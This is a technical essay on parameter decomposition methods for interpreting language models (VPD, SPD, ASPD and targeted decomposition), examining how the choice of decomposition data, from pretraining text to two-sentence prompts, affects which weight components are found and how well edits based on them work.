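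The value of $n$ matters when someone uses the decomposition on other inputs. Suppose a researcher removes the first part to erase the network's response to its first input number. On the input $(0,1)$, the network outputs $(1,3)$. Removing the first part leaves this output unchanged if $n=0$, but changes it to $(-13,3)$ if $n=7$. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect such unpredictable side effects from any decomposition trained only on narrow data, and show similar free weights in a toy model with five features. Adding $(0,1)$ to the dataset favors $n=0$, because this input then needs only the second part, while with any other $n$ it needs both.

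Training doesn't by itself determine $V_\perp$. The gradient of the reconstruction losses with respect to $V$ is a weighted sum of activation vectors, so it also lies in $S$. Ignoring how the optimiser rescales gradients, only the penalty on the residual component can change $V_\perp$, and any split that adds up to the original weights satisfies that penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained without weight decay, which would shrink weights the losses don't need. Much of $V_\perp$ can therefore remain from its random initialisation.

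On very narrow data the span can be tiny. In one experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey study a language model on two three-token prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model reads from left to right, so the first token produces the same activations in both prompts, and each matrix receives at most five different input vectors. These span at most five dimensions, out of 768 for most of the matrices and 3,072 for the rest. These two prompts alone would leave more than 99% of each matrix's input directions unconstrained.

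A broad collection of text probably spans the whole space, but it need not constrain every direction equally. If the parts in use differ from the matrix by an error $E$, the average squared error at the matrix's output is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Ex_i\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(E\,\Sigma\,E^\top\big),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_ix_i^\top .$$

This squared error is zero exactly when $E$ vanishes on $S$, and small when $E$ acts mainly along directions in which the activations are usually weak. Cao and colleagues train on this kind of error at the output of a single matrix. In VPD, errors also pass through later layers, which may be insensitive to them even inside $S$.

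Cao and colleagues also leave out the penalty that ties the sum of the parts to the original weights, because they found that the extra terms of VPD's loss had mixed or negative effects in their method. So even the sum of their parts is unconstrained outside $S$, whereas in VPD the sum must still match the original matrix there and only its division into parts is arbitrary.

The support also matters in ways that its span doesn't capture. In the earlier example of the two-by-two matrix that returns its input unchanged, inputs with only one nonzero number span the whole plane, and so do inputs whose two numbers have equal size. Either dataset completely determines what the matrix does, but they favour different splits because different parts are inactive on each.

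### Frequency

A dataset that mixes these two kinds of input shows what frequency can do. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the inputs have a single nonzero number, and the rest have two numbers of equal size, with equal or opposite signs. The split along the axes needs one part on the first kind of input and two on the second, and the diagonal split needs two and one. The average number of parts per input is

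$$q+2(1-q)=2-q\quad\text{(axes)},\qquad 2q+(1-q)=1+q\quad\text{(diagonals)}.$$

The axes have the lower importance loss if $q$ is above one half, and the diagonals do if it is below. Both splits are exact, and both pass every ablation test on every input. Moving $q$ from 0.51 to 0.49 leaves the weights and the set of inputs that can occur unchanged, but the best split becomes an entirely different pair of matrices. This example is linear, and in a real network the nonlinear functions may rule out one of the splits. Where they don't, the proportions of the dataset determine which of the otherwise equally good splits is best.

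It is tempting to conclude that the method will simply neglect rare mechanisms, but the losses don't work that way. Suppose the network needs a mechanism at a fraction $p$ of positions, and that ablating it there raises the KL divergence by $d$. Counting the mechanism as important where the network needs it reduces the average reconstruction loss by $pd$. If each use costs $c$ in sparsity losses, the average cost is $pc$. Keeping the mechanism pays if

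$$pd>pc,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d>c,$$

and $p$ has cancelled. A mechanism that the network needs once in a million positions is as worth keeping as one it needs on every line, if it makes the same difference when it is in use.

The SPD paper contains a stronger statement about an idealised setting. If there is no batch noise, arithmetic is exact and idle mechanisms have no influence at all on the output, Bushnaq and colleagues expect any positive importance penalty, however small, to make the desired decomposition the best one. When the penalty is vanishingly small, $c$ is practically zero, so every mechanism that makes any difference on any input in the support is worth including despite the penalty.

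In VPD the cost per use does depend on frequency, but in favour of rare mechanisms. The importance loss has a coefficient of $2\times10^{-4}$ and the frequency loss one of $10^{-4}$, so for a subcomponent that is fully important at $s$ positions in the batch,

$$c=10^{-4}\,\big(2+\log_2(1+s)\big).$$

The penalty per use is 0.0003 for a subcomponent used at a single position in a batch and 0.0016 for one used at half of the batch's 32,768 positions. The reconstruction losses have a coefficient of one half each, so this penalty is roughly the amount by which a subcomponent has to reduce the divergence each time it is used. A subcomponent used half the time has to reduce it by more than five times as much per use as one used once per batch.

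Rare mechanisms can still go missing in practice, and one reason is that a matrix may have fewer subcomponents than mechanisms. Giving a subcomponent to a mechanism lowers the total loss by $p(d-c)$, so here the benefit is proportional to $p$. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend providing more subcomponents than necessary, within roughly a factor of two of the true number, and estimating that number from an exploratory run by averaging the importances over a batch. A subcomponent that the model needs at one position in a million has about a 3% chance of occurring in a batch of 32,768 positions. An estimate from a single batch would therefore miss nearly all such subcomponents, though the surplus leaves some room for them.

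Sample size is another limit. A mechanism that the model needs once in a billion positions would occur about 13 times in the 13 billion positions of VPD's main run, and about twice in the two billion tokens used by Cao and colleagues. Training would have only those few occurrences from which to shape the subcomponent and teach the importance network to recognise when it matters. The argument that $p$ cancels applies at the minimum of the loss, and a finite run may stop well short of that minimum.

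Even if training finds a rare part, the analysis may leave it out, either because it falls below the threshold for counting as alive or because of other filters. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, because the rest fire too rarely for the examples to be informative. Cao and colleagues match components with activation features on a sample of a million tokens. A component that fires on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in that sample. They also remove extremely sparse and extremely dense components before measuring how much components overlap. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the published scores mostly describe parts that are common in the chosen dataset.

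### Co-occurrence

Whether two mechanisms get a subcomponent each or share one depends on when the network needs them. The importance loss is the same either way if the network never needs both on the same input, but sharing lowers it if the network ever does, because a shared subcomponent counts only once on those inputs.

In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along $V$ and another when they pointed strongly the opposite way. They also give a theoretical example called ping-pong superposition, in which a network fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same source neurons or the same target neurons, so each group sums to a rank-one matrix.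 Eight merged subcomponents can therefore replace the 64, and the importance loss is one per position in both cases.

The frequency loss is lower for the separate solution than for the merged one. If the network uses all 64 circuits equally often, each merged subcomponent is important at 4,096 of the 32,768 positions in a batch, and each separate one at 512. The frequency loss per use is then $\log_2 4097\approx12$ for the merged solution and $\log_2 513\approx9$ for the separate one. Each halving of a subcomponent's frequency lowers this loss by about one unit, and splitting groups of eight into single circuits halves the frequency three times.

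When mechanisms sometimes coincide, the two losses pull in opposite directions. Suppose that a batch has 1,000 positions, that the network needs each of two mechanisms at 100 of them, and that the losses have equal coefficients. Two separate subcomponents cost

$$2\times0.1\times\big(1+\log_2 101\big)\approx1.53,$$

no matter how much their positions overlap. For a merged subcomponent, let $u$ be the number of positions where the network needs at least one of the mechanisms. It costs

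$$\frac{u}{1000}\big(1+\log_2(1+u)\big).$$

| Positions needing both | Positions needing at least one ($u$) | Cost if merged | Cost if separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.730 | 1.532 |
| 10 | 190 | 1.630 | 1.532 |
| 20 | 180 | 1.530 | 1.532 |
| 50 | 150 | 1.236 | 1.532 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.766 | 1.532 |

Merging becomes favorable once the mechanisms coincide at about 2% of positions, twice the 1% expected if they were independent. A modest association is therefore enough, since at this threshold the network still uses each mechanism without the other four times out of five.

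The borderline is lower under VPD's published settings. With the frequency loss weighted half as much as the importance loss and 32,768 positions per batch, merging two such mechanisms reduces the weighted sum of these losses once they coincide at about 1.2% of positions. Under the same settings, if the network needs each of two independent mechanisms at more than about 12% of positions, they coincide often enough by chance for merging to reduce that sum.

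All of this applies only if a single subcomponent can implement both mechanisms. A subcomponent has rank one, and the sum $U_AV_A^\top+U_BV_B^\top$ of two rank-one matrices has rank one only if the two read the same direction or write the same direction. Most pairs of mechanisms in a large matrix presumably do neither, so one subcomponent cannot replace both on every possible input, however often they occur together.

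On a narrow dataset the condition is weaker, because the merged matrix has to be right only on the inputs that occur. Take again the two-by-two matrix that returns its input unchanged, and suppose that every input is a multiple of $(1,2)$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part has rank one and gives the right output on every input, and the second gives zero. The natural split, with one part for each number, would need two parts on every input. Vigouroux and Sharkey write that, more generally, merging can occur when two subcomponents are always active together on the chosen inputs and the numbers $V^\top x$ they compute are constant. They report signs of this in a small language model. The example shows that the numbers can vary as long as their ratio is fixed. A dataset that always presents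 two mechanisms in the same proportion affects support as well as co-occurrence, because it also removes the direction in which the mechanisms differ.

VPD will use two subcomponents for a pair of mechanisms that cannot share one, but these subcomponents need not match the mechanisms. Each could instead be a mixture of both, and then the model would need both mixtures wherever it needs either mechanism. Suppose the mechanisms coincide at 90 of their 100 positions. Subcomponents that match the mechanisms have a penalty of 1.53, as before, while the mixtures are both important at 110 positions and have a penalty of 1.71. At 99 shared positions, the mixtures' penalty falls to 1.55. The correct split has the lower penalty as long as the network ever uses one mechanism without the other, but the difference approaches zero as the mechanisms coincide more often.

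In the LessWrong discussion, the developer who expected trouble with circuits that are always active made much the same point about circuits that are active very often. Separating them would lower the training loss unless the model uses them at exactly the same times, but the developer didn't know whether the optimisation would currently manage it under realistic conditions. The shrinking margin is a reason for doubt, since a one per cent difference in the sparsity losses is easily lost among other errors. Constant use isn't an obstacle in itself, however. The developer's example was a generic attention behaviour, looking at the previous token, which VPD captures with one subcomponent in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, both used on nearly every token. These two can't be mixed because they belong to different matrices.

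If two mechanisms in the same matrix always occur together, no loss term is lower for one division than for another. In the SPD paper, for example, the output matrix of the toy model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons split into 50 subcomponents that were all active together. Individually, the subcomponents looked noisy and followed no particular directions. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this harmless because the 50 always act together and add up to the right matrix, which suggests interpreting them as a group.

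Forming the groups again depends on co-occurrence. VPD's clustering procedure weighs the cost of listing more components against the cost of describing larger ones, and a setting $\alpha$ controls the balance. For two equally frequent subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues derive that the procedure merges them if

$$\alpha<\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $k$ is the number of components and $\rho$ the probability that one subcomponent is important when the other is. With $k$ near 10,000, the last factor is about 6.6. At $\alpha=6.6$ a pair merges if $\rho$ is above one half, and at $\alpha=1$ if it is above 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. The procedure also compares importances only at the same position, so it can't group a query subcomponent with a key subcomponent that does its part of the job several tokens earlier.

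Some evidence suggests that components that often fire together are also hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one matrix of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They measured the overlap of two components as the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. The average overlap was 0.44, so two equally frequent components with that overlap would each fire on about 61% of the tokens where the other does. In a separate test, a language model had to pick out, from five examples, the one that came from a different component. VPD's components scored 0.20, which is no better than guessing. The components from Cao and colleagues' own method had an overlap of 0.03 and scored 0.62. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to VPD's training signal, which has to travel through all the later layers, so the overlap may be a symptom of the problem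 rather than its cause. Still, if many components are always on together and their directions are arbitrary, one would expect them to be unreadable.

The frequency loss barely favours separating rare mechanisms, because VPD computes it batch by batch. Suppose a merged subcomponent holds two independent mechanisms that the model needs at one position in a million each. Both occur in the same batch only about once in a thousand batches. In every other batch, the merged subcomponent adds the same loss as two separate ones would. Averaged over all its uses, splitting it therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.02 per use, compared with nearly 1 for common mechanisms. If the relevant texts were a thousand times as frequent, both mechanisms would occur in practically every batch and the reduction would be about 0.98. A decomposition can thus capture a rare mechanism but leave it merged with another,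 and a dataset with more of the relevant text can separate them.

Additional text helps keep two mechanisms separate mainly when it requires one without the other, because each such text makes a merged subcomponent less favorable. In the example with 1,000 positions, doubling the dataset with text that involves neither mechanism halves the number of uses of each in a batch of the same size, but raises the share of uses that must coincide before merging is favored only from about 20% to 22%. Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing target inputs that split the components of interest as finely as the researcher wants and activate as few others as possible.

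## Decomposing over the pretraining data

A model's pretraining text is the natural first choice of decomposition data. The model acquired its mechanisms because they helped it predict that text, so the text should contain inputs that need them. Bushnaq and colleagues could use it because they trained their four-layer model themselves, on the public Pile. The developers of most larger models keep their training text private, so anyone decomposing one of those models needs a substitute.

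### The four-layer model

At an average position in the Pile, about 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero. That is about 2% of the 9,972 alive subcomponents, an average of eight or nine in each of the 24 matrices. The first layer has 3,709 alive subcomponents, while the second has only 848. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of the second layer is somewhat pathological.

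With the model and the text fixed, the number of alive subcomponents doesn't seem to depend on how many VPD has available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. By a different count, which includes every subcomponent active at least once per million tokens, all the runs ended with between 6,500 and 7,000. They did not repeat the test with a different text, so it doesn't show whether the number depends only on the model or also on the Pile.

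Bushnaq and colleagues measured the masked model's prediction loss on validation text to see how much of the model's behaviour the subcomponents account for. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They also expressed each loss as a share of the original training run, by finding the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

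| What remains of the weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the residual | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
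| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.94 to choosing among 19. The original model had already reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the difference is larger than it may look. Removing the unimportant subcomponents completely gives a loss 0.10 higher than scaling them down at random. If they made no difference, the two losses would be the same, so together they still contribute something to the predictions.

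Adversarial ablation does far more damage. With longer searches, the KL divergence from the original model reaches 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277\approx10.8$, so these ablated models are confidently wrong, even on text from the Pile.

All these losses are averages over the Pile's mixture of text, so they can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of input. If the loss rose by 5 at one position in a thousand, enough to ruin the predictions there, the average would rise by only 0.005. The table gives no information about text that the Pile lacks. One could compute the same losses on any other text without further training, and a large gap between the two sets of figures would show that the decomposition does not transfer.

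Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on SimpleStories, a much narrower dataset than the Pile, and decomposed it over the same stories. They found its components and circuits cleaner than the Pile model's. Because both the model and the text were simpler, the comparison doesn't show how much the decomposition data contributed. Separating the two effects would require decomposing the Pile model over SimpleStories.

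### Refitting importances on chosen prompts

A decomposition made on broad text usually gives more detail than a question about one behaviour requires. Even a simple prompt tends to involve hundreds of subcomponents, many of which serve predictions that the question isn't about. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep the vectors $U$ and $V$ fixed and fit new causal importances to a single prompt. If $y$ is the token of interest and $t^*$ the position at which the model predicts it, they minimise

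$$-\tfrac12\ln p_{\text{rand}}(y\mid x,t^*)-\tfrac12\ln p_{\text{adv}}(y\mid x,t^*)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}(\tilde g).$$

Here $p_{\text{rand}}$ and $p_{\text{adv}}$ are the probabilities of $y$ under random and adversarial masks, and $\tilde g$ are the new importances, one for each subcomponent at each position. The search starts from the importance network's values and considers only subcomponents whose values are above zero, so it can drop subcomponents but not add any. It typically converges within a few hundred steps, compared with 400,000 for the full decomposition.

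With a single prompt, the adversary cannot share its ablation across inputs, and it could exploit the noise from thousands of idle subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let it choose masks only for the subcomponents that were initially important on the prompt, and give the others random masks. This protection relies on the importance network, and therefore on the Pile, to identify the idle subcomponents.

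One case study uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Refitting leaves 150 subcomponents, and the strongest contributions come through two pathways. One starts at "princess" and uses the last layer's attention to carry the information that the princess is female to the next position. The other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The original model's top prediction changes to "his" when a single subcomponent at the end of the first pathway is removed.

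Bushnaq and colleagues also refitted the importances without random or adversarial masks, instead scaling each subcomponent by its new importance. Only six subcomponents remained, and they almost exactly match the main steps of the two pathways.

| Probability of "her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by importance | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

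The six subcomponents are enough to produce the right word, even when "lady" replaces "princess". But the last row shows that subcomponents outside the six can still destroy the prediction, so the six are far from a full explanation of it. Many of the 150 presumably suppress other words that the model might have predicted.

The refitted importances also don't capture the model's uncertainty. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, but they give it almost 1 because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the chosen word rises. They therefore show what the model needs in order to predict "her", but not why it gives the word a probability of 0.586. To study that, one can replace the first two terms of the loss with the KL divergence from the model's full prediction at that position, an option that Bushnaq and colleagues mention.

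The similar sentence "The prince lost his crown" gives some idea of how far such findings carry over. Refitting leaves 160 subcomponents for it. Of the 150 found for the princess, 95 appear again at the same positions, including the pathway from the verb. The subcomponents that transmit femaleness are absent. The two analyses can be compared in this way only because both use the same fixed subcomponents, since decomposing each sentence separately would have produced a separate set of vectors.

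The fixed vectors also limit what refitting can do. One subcomponent in the first pathway responds to female names and other text about women, but also to various unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. If it combines two mechanisms, no choice of importances can separate them. Separating them would require new vectors, such as those Vigouroux and Sharkey trained for the same model on CSS code.

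### Suppressing German

If the subcomponents correspond to real mechanisms, changing one should alter a single ability without affecting others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons. They gave it a new write direction so the model completed every emoticon as a surprised face. They compared this edit with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, since the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to emoticons.

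A later experiment at Goodfire, also in 2026, used the same decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. It kept all the directions and trained only the strengths of chosen subcomponents, that is, the factors $m_c$ in

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top+\Delta .$$

Training raised the loss on German towards 10.8, the value for uniform guessing, and penalised changes to the predictions on English text. The researcher had meant to protect everything except German but specified only English by mistake. This made the experiment more informative, because nothing in the training protected French, Spanish or Italian.

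The first version trained the strengths of 16 subcomponents connected with German. It removed German but often ruined the other three languages, as the adapters did, possibly because most of the subcomponents weren't specific to German. The automatic labels for 13 of them described foreign text in general, and only one label, for a subcomponent in the last layer's attention, mentioned only German. The researcher then trained the strength of that subcomponent alone.

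In the more successful solutions, the subcomponent's sign flipped. Four German tokens were enough to reduce performance on German to the level of guessing, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. The adapters needed 32 tokens for the same result. Performance on French and Spanish barely changed, but performance on Italian got worse. The passages on which the subcomponent is active suggest that it also responds to Italian, which its label did not mention.

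The four-token figure understates the data behind the edit, as the researcher acknowledged, because the decomposition had already used a great deal of German from the Pile. The breadth of that data also affected the edit's side effects. The Pile contains French and Spanish, so VPD's ablation losses penalised any German subcomponent whose removal changed the predictions on those languages. If the decomposition data had been only English and German, the losses would not have discouraged using one subcomponent for all foreign text.

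Even so, the result goes beyond what VPD's training guarantees. The training tests only masks between 0 and 1, but flipping the sign requires a mask below 0. The model still handled French and Spanish after the flip, which is good evidence that the subcomponent has little effect on them. However, the evidence comes from a familiar kind of text, because the experiment used European Parliament proceedings for all the foreign languages and the Pile includes such proceedings. German chat messages or poems would have been a harder test.

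### Models whose training text is not public

OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, but others have built a public imitation called OpenWebText. No comparable reconstruction exists for Google's Gemma-2-2B or Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues decomposed matrices from all three models using their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). They report using OpenWebText for GPT-2 and an uncopyrighted version of the Pile for the other two, with two billion tokens for each decomposition.

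ASPD begins with a vector of the model's activations $r_t$, taken just before or after the block that contains the matrix. An encoder turns this vector into a long list of feature strengths $g_t$, of which on average 32 are above zero. Each feature belongs to one component of the weight matrix, and the component is switched on exactly when the feature is. The output of the matrix then becomes

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{c:\,g_{t,c}>0}u_c\,(v_c^\top x_t).$$

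Training reduces both the squared error between $\hat y_t$ and the true output $Wx_t$ and the error of a decoder that rebuilds $r_t$ from the same features. The decoder's error ties ASPD's components more closely to the decomposition data than VPD's, because each component has to correspond to a feature that helps describe the activations on that data. Goodfire's objection that activation methods reveal a good deal about the dataset's structure therefore partly applies to ASPD.

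Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each model. The table uses the intruder test and the measure of overlap from the Gemma comparison above. Guessing scores 0.20 on the intruder test. For the editing test, they removed the components most closely linked to a chosen feature of the output and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the edit was no better than removing components at random.

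| Matrix | Decomposition data | Intruder test: ASPD / VPD | Overlap: ASPD / VPD | Editing: ASPD / VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | OpenWebText | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 3.1 / 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, middle layer | Pile | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.44 | 2.7 / 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, middle layer | Pile | 0.57 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.18 | 6.7 / 0.9 |

In May, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". These results suggest otherwise, at least for VPD in this form. VPD still did poorly on the larger models when its components counted as active only above an importance of 0.01 or 0.1. Adding ASPD's squared error to VPD's loss raised the intruder score only to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen. However, VPD was trained on two billion tokens here, compared with 13 billion in its developers' own run, and they report that several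 of its settings need careful tuning for each new model.

The text might also explain VPD's failures, since VPD had worked on a model trained on the Pile and failed on models trained on something else. The comparison can't settle this, because Cao and colleagues used only one text per model. GPT-2 differs from the other two models in its text, but also in its size and in the kind and depth of the matrix. ASPD's results count against the simplest version of this explanation. ASPD found readable components in Gemma and Qwen with the same text, the Pile, so that text must activate a fair amount of structure in both models.

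The Pile does not exercise everything Qwen-3-8B can do. It dates from 2020 and is mostly English, while Qwen-3-8B is also fluent in Chinese. A component for Chinese grammar would seldom be active on the Pile, and its absence would barely affect scores on the intruder test, which draws its examples from components that are active in the sample. High scores on substitute text therefore show that the components found are good, but not how many of the model's mechanisms the text left out.

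Engineers who compress models face a similar problem. *FlexRank*, for instance, replaces each weight matrix with a product of two smaller ones. *FlexRank* (2026) fits them to activations from a stand-in "calibration dataset" by minimising the average of $\lVert(W-UV^\top)x\rVert^2$. The sample should be large enough to capture the principal directions of the data. That is a weaker demand than parameter decomposition makes, because the average depends on the text only through the matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $xx^\top$. In the earlier two-by-two example, take inputs of length 1. If half of them lie along each axis, then

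$$\Sigma=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and if half lie along each diagonal, $\Sigma$ is exactly the same. For compression, the two datasets are interchangeable. Parameter decomposition splits the matrix along the axes with the first and along the diagonals with the second. A substitute text can thus match the training text perfectly by the standards of compression and still lead to different parts.

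### Models trained further after pretraining

Most models people use are trained further after pretraining, for example on conversations or problems with checkable answers. Cao and colleagues describe all their models as pretrained, but Alibaba gives the plain name Qwen-3-8B to a version it trained further for conversation and reasoning. If they decomposed that version, the model had later training on formatted conversations, which the Pile lacks.

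The final weights are $W_{\text{base}}+D$, where $D$ is the change made by the later training. If part of $D$ reads a direction that is active only in conversations, decomposing over ordinary web text does not determine which subcomponents will contain that part. Pretraining text alone is therefore a poor choice for studying what the later training did.

Using only conversations has the opposite drawback. The model needs English grammar in every English conversation, and perhaps also a mechanism that keeps its tone helpful. Web text helps to separate the two because it requires grammar but not the helpful tone. This is a reason to use a mixture, whichever kind of text the researcher cares about more.

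The proportions are harder to choose. Matching the proportions used to train the model would probably leave very little room for conversations, because developers usually train on far less text after pretraining than during it. If conversations made up one in a thousand positions, a batch of 32,768 would contain about 33 from conversations. Under VPD's published settings, a subcomponent that the model needs at all of these positions incurs a penalty of about 0.0007 per use. If conversations made up half of the data, the penalty would be 0.0016. The larger share raises the penalty per use but provides about 500 times as many training examples, and the extra examples are likely to matter more than the higher penalty for a mechanism that clearly affects the output.

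How much this matters depends on what further training does to a network. Many researchers suspect that it mostly strengthens or weakens abilities the model already has. If so, a decomposition of the base model over pretraining text would already contain the right directions, and the final weights would be close to $\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^\top$ with new strengths $m_c$, as in the German experiment. If further training builds new mechanisms instead, no choice of $m_c$ will bring this sum close to the final weights.

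One could test this. Matrices in the four-layer model have about 415 alive subcomponents on average, and even the smallest matrices have 590,000 entries. A random change to the weights would almost never be a combination of so few subcomponents, so a close fit would be strong evidence for the first view. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose expressing single training steps as changes to existing subcomponents plus whatever is new.

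They also suggest decomposing only the difference $D$, and Cao and colleagues list a related idea, "parameter diffing", as future work. Removing a part of $D$ would move the model partway back to its base version. The smaller the rank of $D$, the fewer degrees of freedom the data have to determine. If $D$ comes from a rank-four adapter and splits into four parts, any two possible splits are related by an invertible four-by-four matrix. For a full matrix of rank 768 split into 768 parts, that matrix is 768-by-768. The data still have to include inputs on which the two versions of the model behave differently, because on all other inputs any part of $D$ can be removed without consequence.

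## Decomposing over a narrow task set

Decomposing a model over billions of tokens uses a lot of compute to study one behaviour, such as how the model completes a particular line of code. Decomposing it only on inputs that show the behaviour uses less, but training on so little data can produce components that reproduce the model's outputs without describing how it computes them.

### Two sentences about athletes

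Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 small over two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 correctly predicts the last word of both. They ran SPD for 20,000 training steps with 768 subcomponents per matrix, using both sentences in every step. Only 96 subcomponents were active on the two sentences, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. Their version of SPD has no residual component, so the inactive subcomponents had to sum to the rest of the weights.

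Three subcomponents in the first layer's MLP (the block of a layer that processes each position separately) turned out to matter for the sport. Two were active only at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", since GPT-2 splits "Kobe" in two, and the third only at "Woods". Christensen and Smith suppressed their directions in the original model by changing the matrix to

$$W-(\hat u^\top W\hat v)\,\hat u\,\hat v^\top,$$

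where $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ are the subcomponent's write and read directions, scaled to length 1. The bracket measures how strongly the whole matrix connects $\hat v$ to $\hat u$, and the edit removes that connection. It takes only the directions from the subcomponent. The amount removed comes from $W$.

Suppressing these directions made the correct sport much less likely in the targeted sentence and had little effect on the other. For Bryant, the largest drop required editing at both the first and last name. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" implies basketball by itself, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, which agrees with earlier findings that language models store the link from athlete to sport separately from the link from sport to athlete.

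They also tested the edits on 100 short facts written by GPT-5, on topics such as the Mona Lisa and the Nile, to check that the result wasn't specific to the two sentences. The edits affected the targeted sentences much more than these facts. This is decent evidence that the edits don't damage GPT-2 in general, but it doesn't show how much they remove. The subcomponent at "Woods" might hold the man's nationality and profession as well as his sport, because the dataset only tests for the sport and so nothing in training favors separating them.

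Christensen and Smith describe another way such a decomposition can go wrong. Two sentences use only a small part of GPT-2, which leaves most subcomponents idle, and training can put new computation into them. If the dataset were a single sentence saying that Tiger Woods plays golf, a handful of rank-one subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly. Every subcomponent in the earlier layers could then have an importance of zero, while idle ones ensure that the subcomponents still sum to GPT-2's weights. The result would be very sparse and predict the correct word, but it wouldn't show how GPT-2 finds the answer. Christensen and Smith often saw something like this, where the last layer kept more active subcomponents than it should and the others became very sparse. On a large dataset, this shortcut raises the training loss because subcomponents made to write "golf" spoil the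 predictions on other text.

The remedy was to add losses that put the decomposed weights into a random selection of layers and leave the original weights in the others. If only the early layers use decomposed weights in some step, and those layers no longer compute what the originals did, the original last layer receives the wrong activations and predicts the wrong word. These partial losses were weighted 100 times as heavily as the losses that replace all the layers together. VPD masks only some of the matrices at each step, which gives similar protection.

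The remedy makes the shortcut harder, but SPD still tests only random ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues object that nobody had checked its language-model decompositions against adversarial ablations, and their results suggest that the difference is large. When they refitted the importances for the sentence about the princess using only random masks, 14 subcomponents remained instead of the 150 found with adversarial masks, and an adversary could still push the probability of "her" below 0.0005. By the adversarial standard, 96 subcomponents are probably too few to account for every prediction in two sentences.

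### How targeted decomposition works

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition, which keeps the narrow dataset but runs general text alongside it. The inputs to be explained are the target data. The non-target data are samples from the text on which the model was trained. As in VPD, every matrix is a sum of subcomponents, with masks $m_i$, and a residual component $\Delta$, with mask $m_\Delta$. Targeted decomposition drops VPD's penalty on the size of $\Delta$, which can therefore hold most of the network. A training step then goes as follows:

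1. On a batch of target data, an adversary chooses the masks that do the most damage. The causal importances limit each $m_i$ as before, and $m_\Delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The subcomponents therefore have to reproduce the output even with $\Delta$ gone. (Random masks do this work early in training, and the adversary joins in after 20% or 80% of the steps, depending on the experiment.)
2. On a batch of non-target data, $m_\Delta$ is always 1, and the method draws the other masks at random between the importance and 1.
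3. The optimiser adds up the gradients from both batches and updates the subcomponents and the importance network.

With $m_\Delta=1$, the masked matrix simplifies to

$$W'=W-\sum_i(1-m_i)\,U_iV_i^\top .$$

This is the original matrix with some subcomponents partly removed, which is what someone editing the model would produce. The reconstruction loss on non-target data therefore directly measures the side effects of such edits.

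Both batches also contribute to the importance loss, and the method depends on this. Take again the matrix whose first part contained an arbitrary number $n$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2n\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1-2n\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

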